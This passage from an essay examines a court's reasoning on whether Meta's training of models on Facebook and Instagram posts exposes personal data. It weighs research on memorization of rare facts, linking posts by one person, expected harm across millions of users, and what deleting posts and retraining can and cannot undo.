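Removing the account name from each post would be a much more serious obstacle, because the model would then have to recognize from the content alone that the posts were by the same person. This is probably hard, since the models in *Connecting the Dots* did poorly on a task where no label linked the examples. If the scrubber missed Oda's name in other people's posts, the name could still serve as a label.

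The argument that single mentions get lost has the best experimental support of the court's reasons. Kandpal and colleagues found that models rarely answer questions about facts that appear in few documents, and Carlini and colleagues found that the fairly small models they tested rarely memorize text that appears only once. But the argument covers only unchanged repetition, not inference or linking. It also applies poorly to people who the court itself expected would appear often in the training data. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized prolific Reddit commenters far more often than occasional ones, and someone who has posted publicly on Facebook since 2009 resembles the prolific group.

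A low risk for each person can still mean harm to many people. If a training set covers $N$ people and a model reveals a correct private detail about each of them with probability $p$, the expected number of people affected is $Np$. With invented figures of 40 million people and a probability of 1 in 100,000, that number is 400. The court assessed the consequences for users in general, which tends to hide such cases.

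The court took some comfort from Meta's promise to leave deleted posts out of later training, so that the information would fade. A model trained from scratch without a post can't have learned anything from it, but may still learn the same fact from a friend's comment. Continuing to train an existing model offers weaker protection. *Sleeping Secrets* examined how private details that direct questions rarely recover can return after further training. Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some people's email addresses and retraining exposed the addresses of others.

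Hamburg's 2024 view has the weakest support of these claims. GPT-2 reproduced a random identifier from a single training document, which is hard to explain if a model holds only general patterns of language. However, the experiments do not show that every model contains retrievable data about everyone in its training text. The EDPB's case-by-case test fits this mixed evidence better than a general rule in either direction.

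Meta is in a better position than any outsider to test whether its training links people across services. It could train models with and without posts by invented users whose details are split between Facebook and Instagram. Pesch argues that the GDPR already allows companies to train and test models purely for research. According to her sources, the court suggested at the hearing that Meta begin with data from only one of its platforms, which would have given researchers something to compare the full model with. Meta replied that this was impossible.
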